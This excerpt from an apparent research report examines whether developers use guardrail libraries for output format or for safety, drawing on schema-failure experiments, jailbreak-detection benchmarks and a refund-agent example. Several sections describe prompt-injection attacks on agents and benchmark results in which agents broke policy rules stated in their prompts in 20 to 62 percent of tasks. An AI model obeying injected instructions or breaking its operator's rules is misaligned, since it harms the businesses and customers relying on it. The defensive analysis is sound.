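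Forum posts come from a wider group of developers. In *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,874 posts about OpenAI's APIs, up to January 2025. About 44% concerned the chat API. The paper's overview of the main challenges includes designing prompts, controlling costs, coping with retired models and connecting to other companies' services, but does not list malformed JSON or harmful output separately.

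This doesn't show that such posts are rare. Chen and colleagues identified topics from the posts' titles alone, because the full text can add noise. A developer whose program failed on a missing field might well have titled the post "error with the chat API" and put the JSON in the body. Problems connecting to other services may also be format problems, since a service usually rejects a request that doesn't match its specification.

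A useful survey would avoid the word "guardrails" in its main questions. It would ask users of a named library which checks their application currently runs, with separate boxes for field names and types, harmful language, personal data, prompt injection and factual support. It would then ask which of these checks they would miss most if the library disappeared. The first question would test the strict reading, and the second would come close to testing the looser one. The survey would also have to include people who had installed the library and then stopped using it.

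## What controlled tests show

Researchers can directly measure how much help developers still need with format by giving models a schema and counting the replies that break it. Source code and surveys don't show this. Experiments can also measure how well a library's safety checks work once someone has turned them on.

### How often models break a schema

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Verma used the oldest way of getting JSON, putting the schema in the prompt and checking the reply with Pydantic. For each question, the model named the people and things involved, then collected facts about them, then wrote an answer. Each step had its own schema, and the prompt told the model to return only JSON. If a reply failed the check, the program sent back the error and allowed up to three more attempts.

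The failure rates varied enormously. These figures are for the standard version of the schemas and count every attempt, including retries:

| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence around the JSON |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence around the JSON |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Returned the schema instead of data |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Broke a length limit |
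| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Broke a naming pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Broke a naming pattern |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Broke a length limit |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Broke a naming pattern |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Broke a naming pattern |

A code fence is a line of three backticks before and after a piece of code. Chat applications use it to display the code neatly. Haiku put one around each of its 475 first replies, although the prompt forbade it. A program can remove a fence with a line or two of code, but when Verma removed the fences and checked the contents again, only 48% of the fenced replies passed. Most of the others also broke a length limit.

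Verma found almost none of the errors that OpenAI describes as typical in its guide. Apart from 38 replies that returned the schema itself, the 3,997 attempts produced one missing field and eight values outside a fixed list. There were no wrong types, though Pydantic's settings allowed it to convert some types automatically.

Models mostly broke finer rules. One rule required identifiers to start with a lower-case letter, but a GPT-5.6 model gave a street address the identifier `888_7th_avenue`. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250. When Verma rechecked the same Sonnet replies against looser length limits, the failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A developer with different rules could therefore see very different failure rates from the same models.

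### Retries mostly worked

The other eight models failed 229 of their 2,421 first attempts, or 9.5%, and retries fixed all but one of these. This is close to the optimistic calculation, which assumes failures are independent, and much better than the one that assumes hard inputs use up all their retries.

Haiku did worse. After retries, 24 of its 475 failures (about 5%) remained, all because the final reply broke a length limit. The first reply had broken the same limit each time, but the error message reported only invalid JSON, because the fence stopped Pydantic before it could check the length. When an error message first reported the length problem, the model had only one or two attempts left. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, but didn't test this. The experiment also didn't include retries without an error message, so it can't separate the effect of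 the message from the effect of a second chance.

Verma's whole validation and retry loop is a short Python function built around Pydantic, with no guardrail library. So a developer who needs validation doesn't necessarily need a package like Guardrails AI.

### What native structured output would leave

Verma didn't test native structured output, but it's possible to estimate which of the 1,126 failures it would have prevented:

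- About 384 (34%) involved only a fence, stray text, a returned schema, or a missing or disallowed value. Schema enforcement should prevent nearly all of these.
- 590 (52%) broke a length limit, which none of the three large providers enforces.
- 152 (13%) broke a naming pattern, which constrained decoding can enforce in principle.

Haiku produced 78% of the failures, so these shares mostly reflect one model. They still suggest that a developer with strict length limits would have to keep checking replies after switching to native structured output.

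Rules that connect several fields are another possible reason to keep checking. Verma included four, such as a rule that the stated number of facts must match the length of the list. None of the 2,875 attempts that reached these checks broke one. However, counting up to eight facts is easy, and an invoice with many lines could well lead to more errors.

Verma's schemas were also small. JSONSchemaBench, the January 2025 benchmark, used thousands of real schemas, some with hundreds of fields. Geng and colleagues gave them to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, first alone and then with several constrained-decoding tools, of which Guidance did best on most of the collections. They tested OpenAI's service with its own model, so its column isn't strictly comparable:

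| Schemas | Llama alone | Llama with Guidance | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% |
| 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% |

Each percentage is the share of schemas for which the system produced valid output. OpenAI's are low because its service rejected most of the larger schemas. A developer with a large schema in early 2025 therefore had to simplify it or use another tool. Google has since added support for more rules, so this comparison probably understates what providers can do now.

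Constrained decoding can save time for people who run their own models. When the schema allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a field's name, Guidance fills it in without running the model. This roughly halved the time per token in these tests, whereas a retry adds an extra model call.

### Valid and wrong

An output that fits its schema can still be wrong, and enforcing the schema may make this more likely. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, measured the effect on small models that can run on a phone or a cheap graphics card. The "constraint tax" is the accuracy a model loses when software enforces a format, compared with a baseline such as asking for the same format in the prompt:

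tax = max(0, baseline accuracy − accuracy with enforcement)

If enforcement improves accuracy, the tax is zero and Ray reports the gain separately.

The clearest case is a calendar test with Qwen2.5-1.5B. In 200 trials, the model had to turn a meeting request into a JSON object with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All the outputs were valid with or without enforcement, but accuracy fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. In one failure, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo and the model booked 180 minutes. The schema required only a whole number of at least 1, so 180 was valid. A retry loop wouldn't have helped, because there was no error to send back, and a toxicity check wouldn't have caught the mistake either.

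All 104 failures under enforcement had a wrong duration, which was the only error in 102 of them. This looks more like a quirk of one field in one setup than a general loss of ability, so the 43.5-point loss is a poor estimate of what other developers would see.

In Ray's broader test, three small models answered simple problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. But many of the correct answers without enforcement were inside JSON that a program couldn't use, so the share that were both correct and usable fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%. Valid outputs with wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a developer who monitored only validity would think the system no longer failed. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with enforcement.

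### Whether the request or the enforcement does the damage

Other experiments give conflicting evidence about the cause of the loss. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, with answers in JSON and three other formats. For the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. These results suggest that a library that puts the schema in the prompt and validates the output afterwards would still lose most of the accuracy that constrained decoding loses.

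The newest commercial models hardly had the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were slightly more accurate on all three subjects with enforced JSON than with free text, and GPT-5.4 nano lost 2 points on science but gained on the other two. GPT-5.4 nano did collapse with enforced XML, another data format, where it filled in placeholders instead of solving the mathematics problems. Most users of native structured output run models closer to these commercial ones than to Ray's small ones.

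*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the loss to enforcement instead. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points on the three models tested, while enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Geng and colleagues had used the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model and found small gains from enforcement, such as from 80.1% to as much as 83.8% on school mathematics problems. Their schema had a field for reasoning before the answer, which may have helped. It can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues' mathematics schemas also had one, and most open models still lost accuracy.

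Format can also affect answers that are neither right nor wrong. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models tasks such as picking a word. For that task, 41% of answers in ordinary chat were "serendipity", compared with 64% when the prompt asked for JSON. Overall, enforcing the schema narrowed the range of answers almost no further, which fits better with the results of Lee and colleagues.

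Letting the model solve the problem first and format the answer afterwards seems to help, whichever explanation is right. Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. In a smaller test, Ray also got the best results from formatting late.

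This evidence gives developers who run small models themselves a reason to check output afterwards rather than use strict enforcement. In Ray's calendar test, a plain request for JSON produced outputs that were just as valid and far more often correct. Users of recent commercial models have much less reason to avoid the provider's schema mode.

### Repair by fixed rules

A library can also try to repair a broken output without calling the model again. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* on diffusion language models, which write many tokens at once instead of one after another. This is faster, but the models often garble the syntax of a tool call, the short command that tells a program which function to run. Asked to find the song "Shape of You", one model picked the right function and title but put stray quotation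 marks and a colon between them, so the program couldn't read the command.

Lu and colleagues took 100 outputs from four such models and applied three simple repairs:

| Repair | Could be parsed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off repeated text at the end | 9 | 8 |
| Extract the first complete bracketed part | 20 | 12 |
| Fix one common error in the arguments | 1 | 1 |
| All three together | 21 | 14 |

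Even after all three repairs, 79 outputs still could not be parsed, and another 7 could be parsed but contained mistakes such as the wrong function or value. The errors were usually too severe for a local fix.

Few developers build products on diffusion models, so these numbers are close to a worst case. Removing code fences from Sonnet 5's replies, by contrast, made 37 of 41 valid. Fixed rules work when the model has produced a good answer with a small formatting error, as recent models from large providers mostly do.

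### How well the safety checks work

Format checks are reliable at the narrow task of finding outputs that break a rule. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tested how reliably Guardrails AI and other products detect attacks in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. The study supports the view that guardrail libraries do more than validate structured output only if it shows that their safety checks are useful. However, all five researchers work at Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing product.

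The scores are F1 scores, which combine how many attacks a product catches with how rarely it raises false alarms. A perfect product scores 1:

| Attack set | Guardrails AI | NeMo Guardrails | Enkrypt AI's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.600 | 0.978 | 0.904 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.619 | 0.917 | 0.843 |
| Long prompts | 0.710 | 0.840 | 1.000 |
| Advanced jailbreaks | 0.662 | 0.974 | 0.986 |
| XTRAM prompt injections | 0.819 | 0.937 | 0.941 |

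Guardrails AI came last of the three on every set. If SAGE contains only attacks, Guardrails AI's score of 0.600 means it caught about 43% of them. Microsoft's Azure service, also in the study, scored lower on the same set, at 0.010.

Several Enkrypt AI researchers had created SAGE, one of the five test sets, and the team compiled two more, the long prompts and the advanced jailbreaks, for this paper. Enkrypt AI's product got its two highest scores on those two. But Guardrails AI also trailed on WildJailbreak and XTRAM, which came from outside Enkrypt AI, so the choice of attacks probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

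Guardrails AI scored between 0.907 and 0.920 on three sets of mostly harmless requests, but only 0.777 on a popular collection of role-play prompts, perhaps because many jailbreaks also begin with role-play. Each check took about a third of a second. NeMo Guardrails, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, took about twice as long on the attacks.

These results describe a product from early 2025 or before. Kumar and colleagues give no version number, and Guardrails AI has since released new versions and stopped running validators on its own servers. The attack tests also did not cover its checks for personal data or unsupported claims. The results suggest that a developer who installed the library at that time to protect against jailbreaks got only partial protection, and that NeMo Guardrails would have been the better choice. Some of those developers may have turned the check off and kept the library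 for JSON, and others may have kept the check because catching some attacks was better than catching none, but the scores can't show which was more common.

### Format as a reason to install a library

Providers now enforce schemas themselves, which removes much of the reason people installed a library for JSON in 2023. Verma's results suggest that the remaining need is mostly to check finer rules, such as length limits, which a developer can do with Pydantic alone. The claim that people use these libraries mainly for format is therefore probably truer of 2023 than of 2026.

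This is an inference from what developers need, and none of these experiments counted users. The old reason also still holds for some developers. A team that switches between providers may prefer putting one schema in the prompt to using several schema modes with different limits. Verma makes this argument for continuing to study prompt-based schemas. A team with its own small model may lose accuracy if it enforces the schema.

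Providers also compete with guardrail libraries on safety. OpenAI has a moderation service, and Amazon sells its own guardrails, which beat Guardrails AI on all five attack sets. But developers have to choose and set up a safety service separately, whereas schema enforcement is an option in the model call itself. Providers have therefore probably taken over more of the format work than of the safety work.

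If native structured output has changed why people install guardrail libraries, the change should appear first in projects that adopted one after 2024. Older projects could make it hard to see for years, since a program that began using Guardrails AI for JSON in 2023 may still do so because nobody has much reason to remove code that works. A study of public source code could look for the change by sorting projects by the date they added the library.

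## When checking format also prevents harm

The counts so far put every check under either format or safety. This split works fairly well for a chatbot, where a missing field breaks the program and an insult upsets the reader. It works less well for an agent, whose output may be an instruction to pay somebody or order a drug. A limit on a number's range can then stop a bad payment or a wrong dose. If many format checks do this, developers who use guardrail libraries "for format" may be using them partly for safety.

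### A refund agent

Suppose the shop from the earlier example lets its support bot pay refunds. A customer complains that a $40 parcel came late, and the model returns this:

```
{
  "action": "refund",
  "order_id": "A-1047",
  "amount": 40,
  "message": "Sorry about the delay. Your refund is on its way."
}
```

The shop's software runs three kinds of check before it pays the refund and sends the message:

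- The schema requires the action to be "refund", "replace" or "escalate", the amount to be a number from 0 to 200, and the message to be text.
- The business rules compare the output with the shop's records. The order must belong to the customer who is logged in, the refund can't exceed the price paid, and a person must approve any refund above $50.
- A content-safety check looks for insults and personal data in the message.

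Each row of this table changes one thing in the correct output:

| Change | What stops it | What would happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is "forty dollars" | Schema (type) | The payment code stops with an error |
| The amount is 4,000 | Schema (range) | The shop loses $3,960 |
| The action is "close_account" | Schema (allowed values) | The customer loses the account, if the software can close accounts |
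| The amount is 180 | Business rules | The shop loses $140 |
| The order belongs to somebody else | Business rules | The shop pays out on a stranger's order |
| The message insults the customer | Content-safety check | The customer reads the insult |
| The message includes another customer's address | Content-safety check | The shop leaks personal data |
| The message promises a voucher that doesn't exist | Nothing | The customer believes it |

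The schema stops three of these outputs. The same few lines of code catch "forty dollars," which would only have broken the program, and 4,000, which would have cost the shop money. So a schema can prevent harm even if the developer wrote it mainly to keep the payment code running.

The $200 limit is crude, though, because the schema doesn't account for what the customer paid. A refund of $180 on a $40 order passes, and only a rule that looks up the order can stop it. A dose limit has the same weakness. A maximum of 1,000 mg of paracetamol would stop an order for 5,000 mg where the doctor meant 500, but it would let an order of 1,000 mg for a small child through.

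### Fields instead of free text

A schema can also prevent harm by limiting what one model can pass to another. Suppose the shop uses one model to read customers' emails and another to pay refunds, and an attacker hides an instruction in an email. If the first model can send a 500-character summary, the summary may carry the instruction to the second model, and it has room for a detailed set of commands. If the first model can send only an order number and one of four reasons for the complaint, it has almost no way to pass the instruction on.

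OpenAI recommends structured outputs as one protection against prompt injection in Agent Builder, a tool for building agents that it launched in October 2025. *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, a report by the security company PromptArmor, lists this advice alongside OpenAI's recommendations to have a person oversee the agent, use recent models, keep untrusted text out of the developer's own instructions, and turn on the Guardrails feature. OpenAI acknowledges that attackers may still manipulate an agent that has these protections.

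Structured outputs and Guardrails are separate items on that list. According to the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder*, the Guardrails step in Agent Builder checks for things like personal data, jailbreaks and hallucinations. Counting only the agents with a Guardrails step would therefore miss developers who added a schema for safety. The agent platform Inkeep uses the word in almost the opposite sense. Its *Guardrails in Visual Builder* describes a Guardrails section that sets the structure of an agent's replies and can forbid free text. Inkeep recommends it for a formatting reason, to pass structured data between the stages of a task, but the setting would also block much of what an attacker could send from one stage to the next.

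Fields make the attacker's job harder, but the attacker can still try to change their values. Akdemir and Levy (2025), who studied prompt injection in résumés, illustrate an attack on a system that sorts applicants' details into fixed categories. The attack is meant to change several categories at once, and every altered value could still be one the schema allows. Similarly, a dishonest customer might get the reading model to report a late parcel as lost. The schema permits both reasons, so the shop would have to check the delivery record.

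### Advice from OWASP and OpenAI

OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes a top ten list of security weaknesses in applications built on language models. The fifth entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers passing a model's output to other software without enough validation. People who write prompts can influence what the model produces, so OWASP advises developers to validate the model's output as they would any user's input. In one scenario, a chat feature turns requests into database queries. A user asks it to delete all the tables, and the software does so because nothing checked the query.

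Several of OWASP's security remedies deal with the format of text. Output encoding rewrites certain characters so that a browser displays code instead of running it. A parameterised query sets the database command in advance and leaves slots for values, so a value can't become a new command.

But a syntax check such as Valid SQL would pass the query that deletes all the tables. HeimdaLLM's *Attack Surface*, part of the documentation for an output-checking library, points out that the consequences of prompt injection depend on the type of structured output. Prompt injection can destroy a database if the output is a query, but only puts a ticket in the wrong queue if it's a priority label.

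OWASP also distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which means trusting output that may be inaccurate or inappropriate. Its advice therefore supports using format checks to prevent harm mostly where another program acts on the output. TechTarget's *How to identify and prevent insecure output handling* similarly recommends checking output against known facts, acceptable formats and safety requirements, which it lists separately.

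OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a better reason to value plain limits. According to OpenAI, the most effective attacks increasingly resemble con artists' tricks. One from 2025 looked like a routine email about a company restructuring and worked 50% of the time in testing. Filters for malicious text usually miss such attacks, because spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie.

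OpenAI therefore recommends designing systems so that a successful attack can do only limited damage. It compares these systems to a human support worker who can give refunds. Some customers will fool the worker, so the employer's software limits how much each customer can get. The $200 maximum in the refund agent's schema works the same way. It stops a $4,000 refund without checking whether the customer is lying. Against this kind of attack, a simple range check could easily prevent more harm than a classifier sold as a safety feature.

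OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends a very basic format check, a limit on how much text a user can enter, partly because it helps prevent prompt injection. For an older tool that runs a model's commands on a developer's computer, OpenAI tells developers to isolate the commands or check them against strict lists of permitted or forbidden commands.

Such lists can also fail. OpenAI explains that an agent isn't fully safe even if it opens only links to trusted sites, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors. A link to an approved address can pass the check and still take the agent somewhere that isn't on the list.

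### Plain rules in three benchmarks

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of what simple checks can do for safety. It studies "symbolic guardrails", which are checks that ordinary code makes using fixed rules, and contrasts them with "neural" guardrails, in which a model judges the text or action. It classifies NeMo Guardrails as neural because running it involves a model as judge.

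A search of research papers from January 2022 to March 2026 found 80 benchmarks that test the safety or security of agents with tools. Of these, 49 include no safety rules for the agent. Another 19 include only goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without explaining what is unsafe. Together these make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only 7 include requirements that somebody could verify from the agent's actions, and the other 5 were unclear.

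A schema or business rule can enforce only what somebody has written down precisely, which limits how often checking format also prevents harm. One benchmark for sales agents includes two almost identically worded questions about whether a potential customer is "qualified". To pass, the agent must refuse one as a privacy violation and answer the other. Hong and colleagues couldn't write a consistent rule that fit both. But benchmarks mainly show what researchers care about, and a shop can probably define its refund limits much more clearly than these papers define "unsafe".

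Hong and colleagues then sorted the requirements in three benchmarks by whether fixed rules could enforce them. The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so they used language models to write one. API validation, in the last column, means checking a tool call before it runs, for example by confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules | API validation is enough |
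|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 16 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) | 61 |

Adding three other simple methods (schema constraints, a fixed step in which the user confirms an action, and prewritten responses) raises the number from 61 to 88, or 95% of the enforceable requirements. The other five need something more complicated, such as blocking every other tool until the user has logged in.

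Plain code can therefore enforce most of the written safety rules in these benchmarks, but most of that code doesn't check format in the usual sense. For example, checking who owns a ticket requires the airline's records. A developer could write that check as a custom validator in Guardrails AI, but none of the library's ready-made format validators could do it. The 74% figure also depends on the choice of benchmarks, and would be 86% without the medical policy that language models wrote.

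For the experiment, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks. The prompt contained the full policy in both cases. They recorded how often an agent broke at least one enforceable rule and how often it completed the task on the first try:

| Test | Model | Tasks with a broken rule, no checks | Success, no checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
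| Airline, 50 tasks | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car, 100 tasks | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, 300 tasks | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, 50 hostile tasks | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, no task in any test had a broken rule, because the software rejected every call that broke a rule it enforced. The more informative result is how often agents without the checks broke rules stated in their prompts. The newer model did so less often, but it still broke rules in one airline task in five, which is a lot for a company that pays out real refunds.

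The checks didn't make the agents worse at their tasks and may have made them better. The gains on the in-car and medical tasks were statistically significant, but those on the airline tasks could easily be chance. An agent with simpler medical tools and no checks succeeded 64% of the time, and the gain over that version could also be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the error messages helped. When the software blocks a call, it returns an error naming the broken rule, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task. The reask loop in Guardrails AI works in much the same way, but on text instead of actions.

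Breaking a rule doesn't always cause harm. For example, a driver may not mind if an in-car assistant changes a setting without the required confirmation. The results also cover only rules that code can enforce, which excludes requirements about tone, invented information and common sense. One airline rule forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably judge what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues mention a cruder rule that code could enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but few airlines would want to explain that rule to customers.

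The researchers also left out ten medical rules that code could have enforced, such as the right dosage unit for each drug, because writing them required medical knowledge they didn't have. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about wrong doses, which are probably the most persuasive example of a harm that a format check prevents.

### Valid and still harmful

The refund agent's three bad messages passed the schema check because the message field accepts any text. The shop could remove that field and let the model choose from ten prewritten messages. Hong and colleagues include this method among their symbolic guardrails. The model could no longer insult anyone or reveal an address, so a list of allowed values would replace the content-safety check. But the model could still wrongly choose the message that tells a customer a refund is on its way. Customers with unusual complaints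 would also get unhelpful replies, and the method wouldn't work for products meant to write text.

Enforcing a limit while the model is writing can also hide attempted fraud. Suppose a customer tricks the model into refunding $1,800, and the provider enforces the $200 maximum through constrained decoding. Once the model has written 180, the software blocks the final zero because 1,800 would exceed the maximum. The shop then receives a valid refund of $180 and no sign that anything went wrong. A validator that checked the finished output would have rejected 1,800, and staff could have investigated. Native structured output is therefore a worse replacement for a guardrail library when the limit is meant to catch fraud than when it is meant to keep a program running.

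Most schemas probably exist to keep programs running. OpenAI's guide to Structured Outputs lists three benefits: reliable types, refusals that a program can detect, and simpler prompts. Only the second concerns safety. When OpenAI launched the feature, it described turning unstructured inputs into structured data as one of the core uses of AI in applications.

The security company Snyk argues that schemas reduce both accidental errors and the "attack surface", the ways an attacker can get at a system. This is true in principle, but how much it matters depends on what the output controls. Rajpal's credit card schema also limited the model's output, but the worst likely result of a bad value was a wrong interest rate in a test project.

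### Sorting checks by their function

One way to sort many of these cases is to ask whether the developer would still want the check if every malformed output were harmless. "Harmless" here means that nobody loses money, gets hurt or has private data exposed, although the program may still fail. The check is there to prevent harm if the developer would no longer want it, and otherwise it has some other purpose.

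| Check | Still wanted? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A ticket's priority is one of four values | Yes | The software can't sort a ticket marked "urgent" |
| The refund amount is a number | Yes | The payment code needs one |
| The refund is at most $200 | No | The limit is only there to prevent losses |
| The order belongs to the customer | No | The payment would go through either way |
| The message contains no insults | No | An insult doesn't break the program |

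A check on format can also prevent harm. A list of allowed actions keeps the software from receiving an action it can't carry out, and may also stop it from closing an account. A check serves both purposes if the developer would still want it if outputs never caused harm, and would also still want it if malformed outputs never broke the program. A count should put such checks in a separate category.

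The answers also depend on what counts as harm. Hong and colleagues include financial and reputational damage to the company that runs the agent. Under that definition, the refund limit is a safety check, and a validator that keeps competitors' names out of a chatbot's answers arguably is too. A narrower definition that counts only harm to people outside the company would exclude both but keep a dose limit. Either definition seems defensible, as long as researchers choose one before they start counting.

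The choice could change some of the earlier results. Weng and colleagues found 398 format checks on agents' replies, compared with 185 approval rules. Of the format checks, 114 test for an allowed value or range. If all 114 were there to prevent harm, safety would lead by 299 to 284, though format would still lead by 747 to 506 once rules that apply before a model call are included. Counting all 114 as safety checks is surely too generous, but nobody has checked how many belong there.

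Source code can partly show whether a format check also prevents harm. A validator that requires a number between 0 and 200 looks the same whether the number is a page count or a payment, so a researcher would have to trace where the program uses the value. The check may well prevent harm if the value ends up in a payment, a prescription or a command that deletes files, but it is more likely to be about format if the value only appears in a report. Few of Guardrails AI's 18 format validators would need this tracing, because errors such as a missing capital letter rarely hurt anyone, but Valid Range and Valid Choices would.

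## Whether adoption counts as transfer of safety research

A check can prevent harm without coming from safety research. The $200 maximum in the refund agent's schema, for example, is the kind of limit a shop sets for a new employee, and it took no AI research to devise. So even if many format checks protect people, a developer who installs a guardrail library to get them may not have adopted anything safety researchers produced.

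For a library to carry a piece of safety research into practice, four conditions have to hold:

1. The method came from safety research.
2. The library contains it.
3. Developers switch it on.
4. It changes outcomes, for example by keeping a harmful reply from reaching a customer.

A download provides no evidence on where the method came from, whether anyone switched it on, or whether it made a difference.

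The conditions also depend on what counts as safety research. A fairly broad definition is work whose stated aim is to stop AI systems from causing harm, which includes toxicity filters and defences against jailbreaks. Some people reserve the term for research on keeping control of very advanced AI. Almost nothing in these libraries would qualify under that narrower definition, which would decide the question in the sceptic's favour before any evidence was considered, so the broad definition is a fairer test.

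### Where structured output came from

The methods for getting structured output have three main sources, and none of them is safety research.

One is semantic parsing, the task of translating ordinary language into a formal language such as database queries. Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021) developed PICARD to help models write valid queries, because many business applications need more exactness than the models could deliver. In one of their examples, a user asks for some professionals' cell phone numbers. The model requests a column called `cell_phone`, but the column is named `cell_number`, so the query fails. PICARD checks the query as the model writes it and rejects the wrong name. With the largest model they tested, unusable queries fell from 12% to 2%. They filed the paper under computational language research and programming languages.

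Programming-language theory is another source. Poesia, Polozov and colleagues (2022), in *Synchromesh*, used an idea from 1964, the Brzozowski derivative. If S is the set of all permitted texts and u is what the model has written so far, the derivative is the set of endings that would complete u correctly:

u⁻¹S = {v : uv ∈ S}

In the support ticket example, the priority must be low, medium, high or critical. After "cr", the derivative contains only "itical", so the model has to continue with that. After "ur", the derivative is empty, so the software would never let the model write "ur". One of the three languages in the experiments describes charts in a restricted form of JSON. With a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, the method raised the share of valid outputs in that language from 55% to 100%, but the share that matched the right chart rose only from 14% to 17%.

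Geng and colleagues list both papers among the early work on constrained decoding. They judge the current tools by speed, the number of schemas they can handle, and the quality of the answers, but not by whether they prevent harm.

Validation after the fact comes from ordinary data processing. Programmers needed to check web forms and configuration files long before they needed to check chatbot output, and by 2021 other researchers had collected more than 6,000 JSON schemas from public code. Pydantic belongs to the same tradition, and it was one of Rajpal's two main inspirations for Guardrails AI.

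As a small exception, Poesia and colleagues mention that errors in generated code can go unnoticed and create security vulnerabilities. But this is one remark in a paper about making code generation more reliable, which is weak grounds for calling the whole line of work safety research.

### Three validators

These conditions give different results for three validators from the Guardrails AI catalogue:

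| Condition | Valid Length | Shield Gemma | Provenance NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came from safety research | No | Yes | Debatable |
| Is in the library | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developers switch it on | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Changes outcomes | Only if set to act on failures | Only if set to act on failures | Unknown |

Guardrails AI's *Valid Length* (2024) gives the example of a list of hair products that is limited to two entries and fails when a third is added. This check is plain data validation, as is checking that text parses as JSON, so the use of either one, however wide, isn't evidence that safety research has spread.

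Shield Gemma is a much stronger example of transfer from safety research. The validator runs the smallest of three models from Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024), a paper about detecting harmful prompts and replies. Google's team had language models write about 120,000 examples, many of them meant to provoke harmful replies, and added 14,000 from a dataset Anthropic had released. The team then selected 15,000 for people to label, with three raters per example, and used 10,500 for training. Some of the research behind the validator is older, since the team also cites Perspective API, a Google tool from 2017 for detecting toxic language online, but the aim throughout was to prevent harm.

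The model reads a policy, such as a ban on harassment, and answers whether the text violates it. In Google's tests, the score was

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 20%, the score is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The validator fails any text that scores above a threshold, 0.5 by default. In the example from Guardrails AI's *Shield Gemma* (2024), "How to bully the most amount of people" scores 0.97.

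A developer still has to do some work before the validator changes an outcome. Guardrails AI recommends checking one policy at a time, so a developer who worries about harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content needs four checks. The validator was also designed to run only on a remote server. Guardrails AI planned to close its own servers in August 2026, so a developer now presumably has to host the model somewhere else. The default action on failure is `noop`, so the customer still gets the insult unless the developer chooses another action.

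The model also makes mistakes. On Google's test set of replies, its F1 score was 0.743 at the best threshold. If it missed harmful replies as often as it raised false alarms, it caught about 74% of the harmful ones, and about 26% of its alarms were false. Around 41% of the test examples were harmful. A much smaller share of a shop's support bot's replies would be harmful, so a much larger share of the model's alarms would be false, and a developer might well get tired of them and turn the check off.

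Provenance NLI is the doubtful case. This validator compares a model's answer with a source text and removes claims that the source doesn't support. Its method comes from general language research, where researchers have long used natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, to test how well software understands language. But many safety researchers count invented facts as a safety problem, and an invented dose in a medical answer could hurt somebody. A count of research transfer could reasonably include or exclude this validator, so it should give totals with and without it.

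Nobody has published how many developers switch on any of the three.

### How academic surveys classify Guardrails AI

Researchers who review guardrails tend to describe Guardrails AI as a safety system. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, define guardrails as a set of "safety measures" and compare six tools on eight properties, such as toxicity, fairness and privacy. They credit Guardrails AI with five. The eight properties don't include output format, which the library's first README listed first among its jobs.

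The survey's own description of the library is closer to that README. It describes Guardrails AI as adding guarantees of structure, type and quality, with specifications that describe the output's format. A developer can add a separate classifier for toxicity. The table apparently records what a developer could do with each tool. It also lists Guidance and LMQL, two tools for controlling how a model generates text, as handling toxicity, although the survey describes Guidance as well suited to producing JSON.

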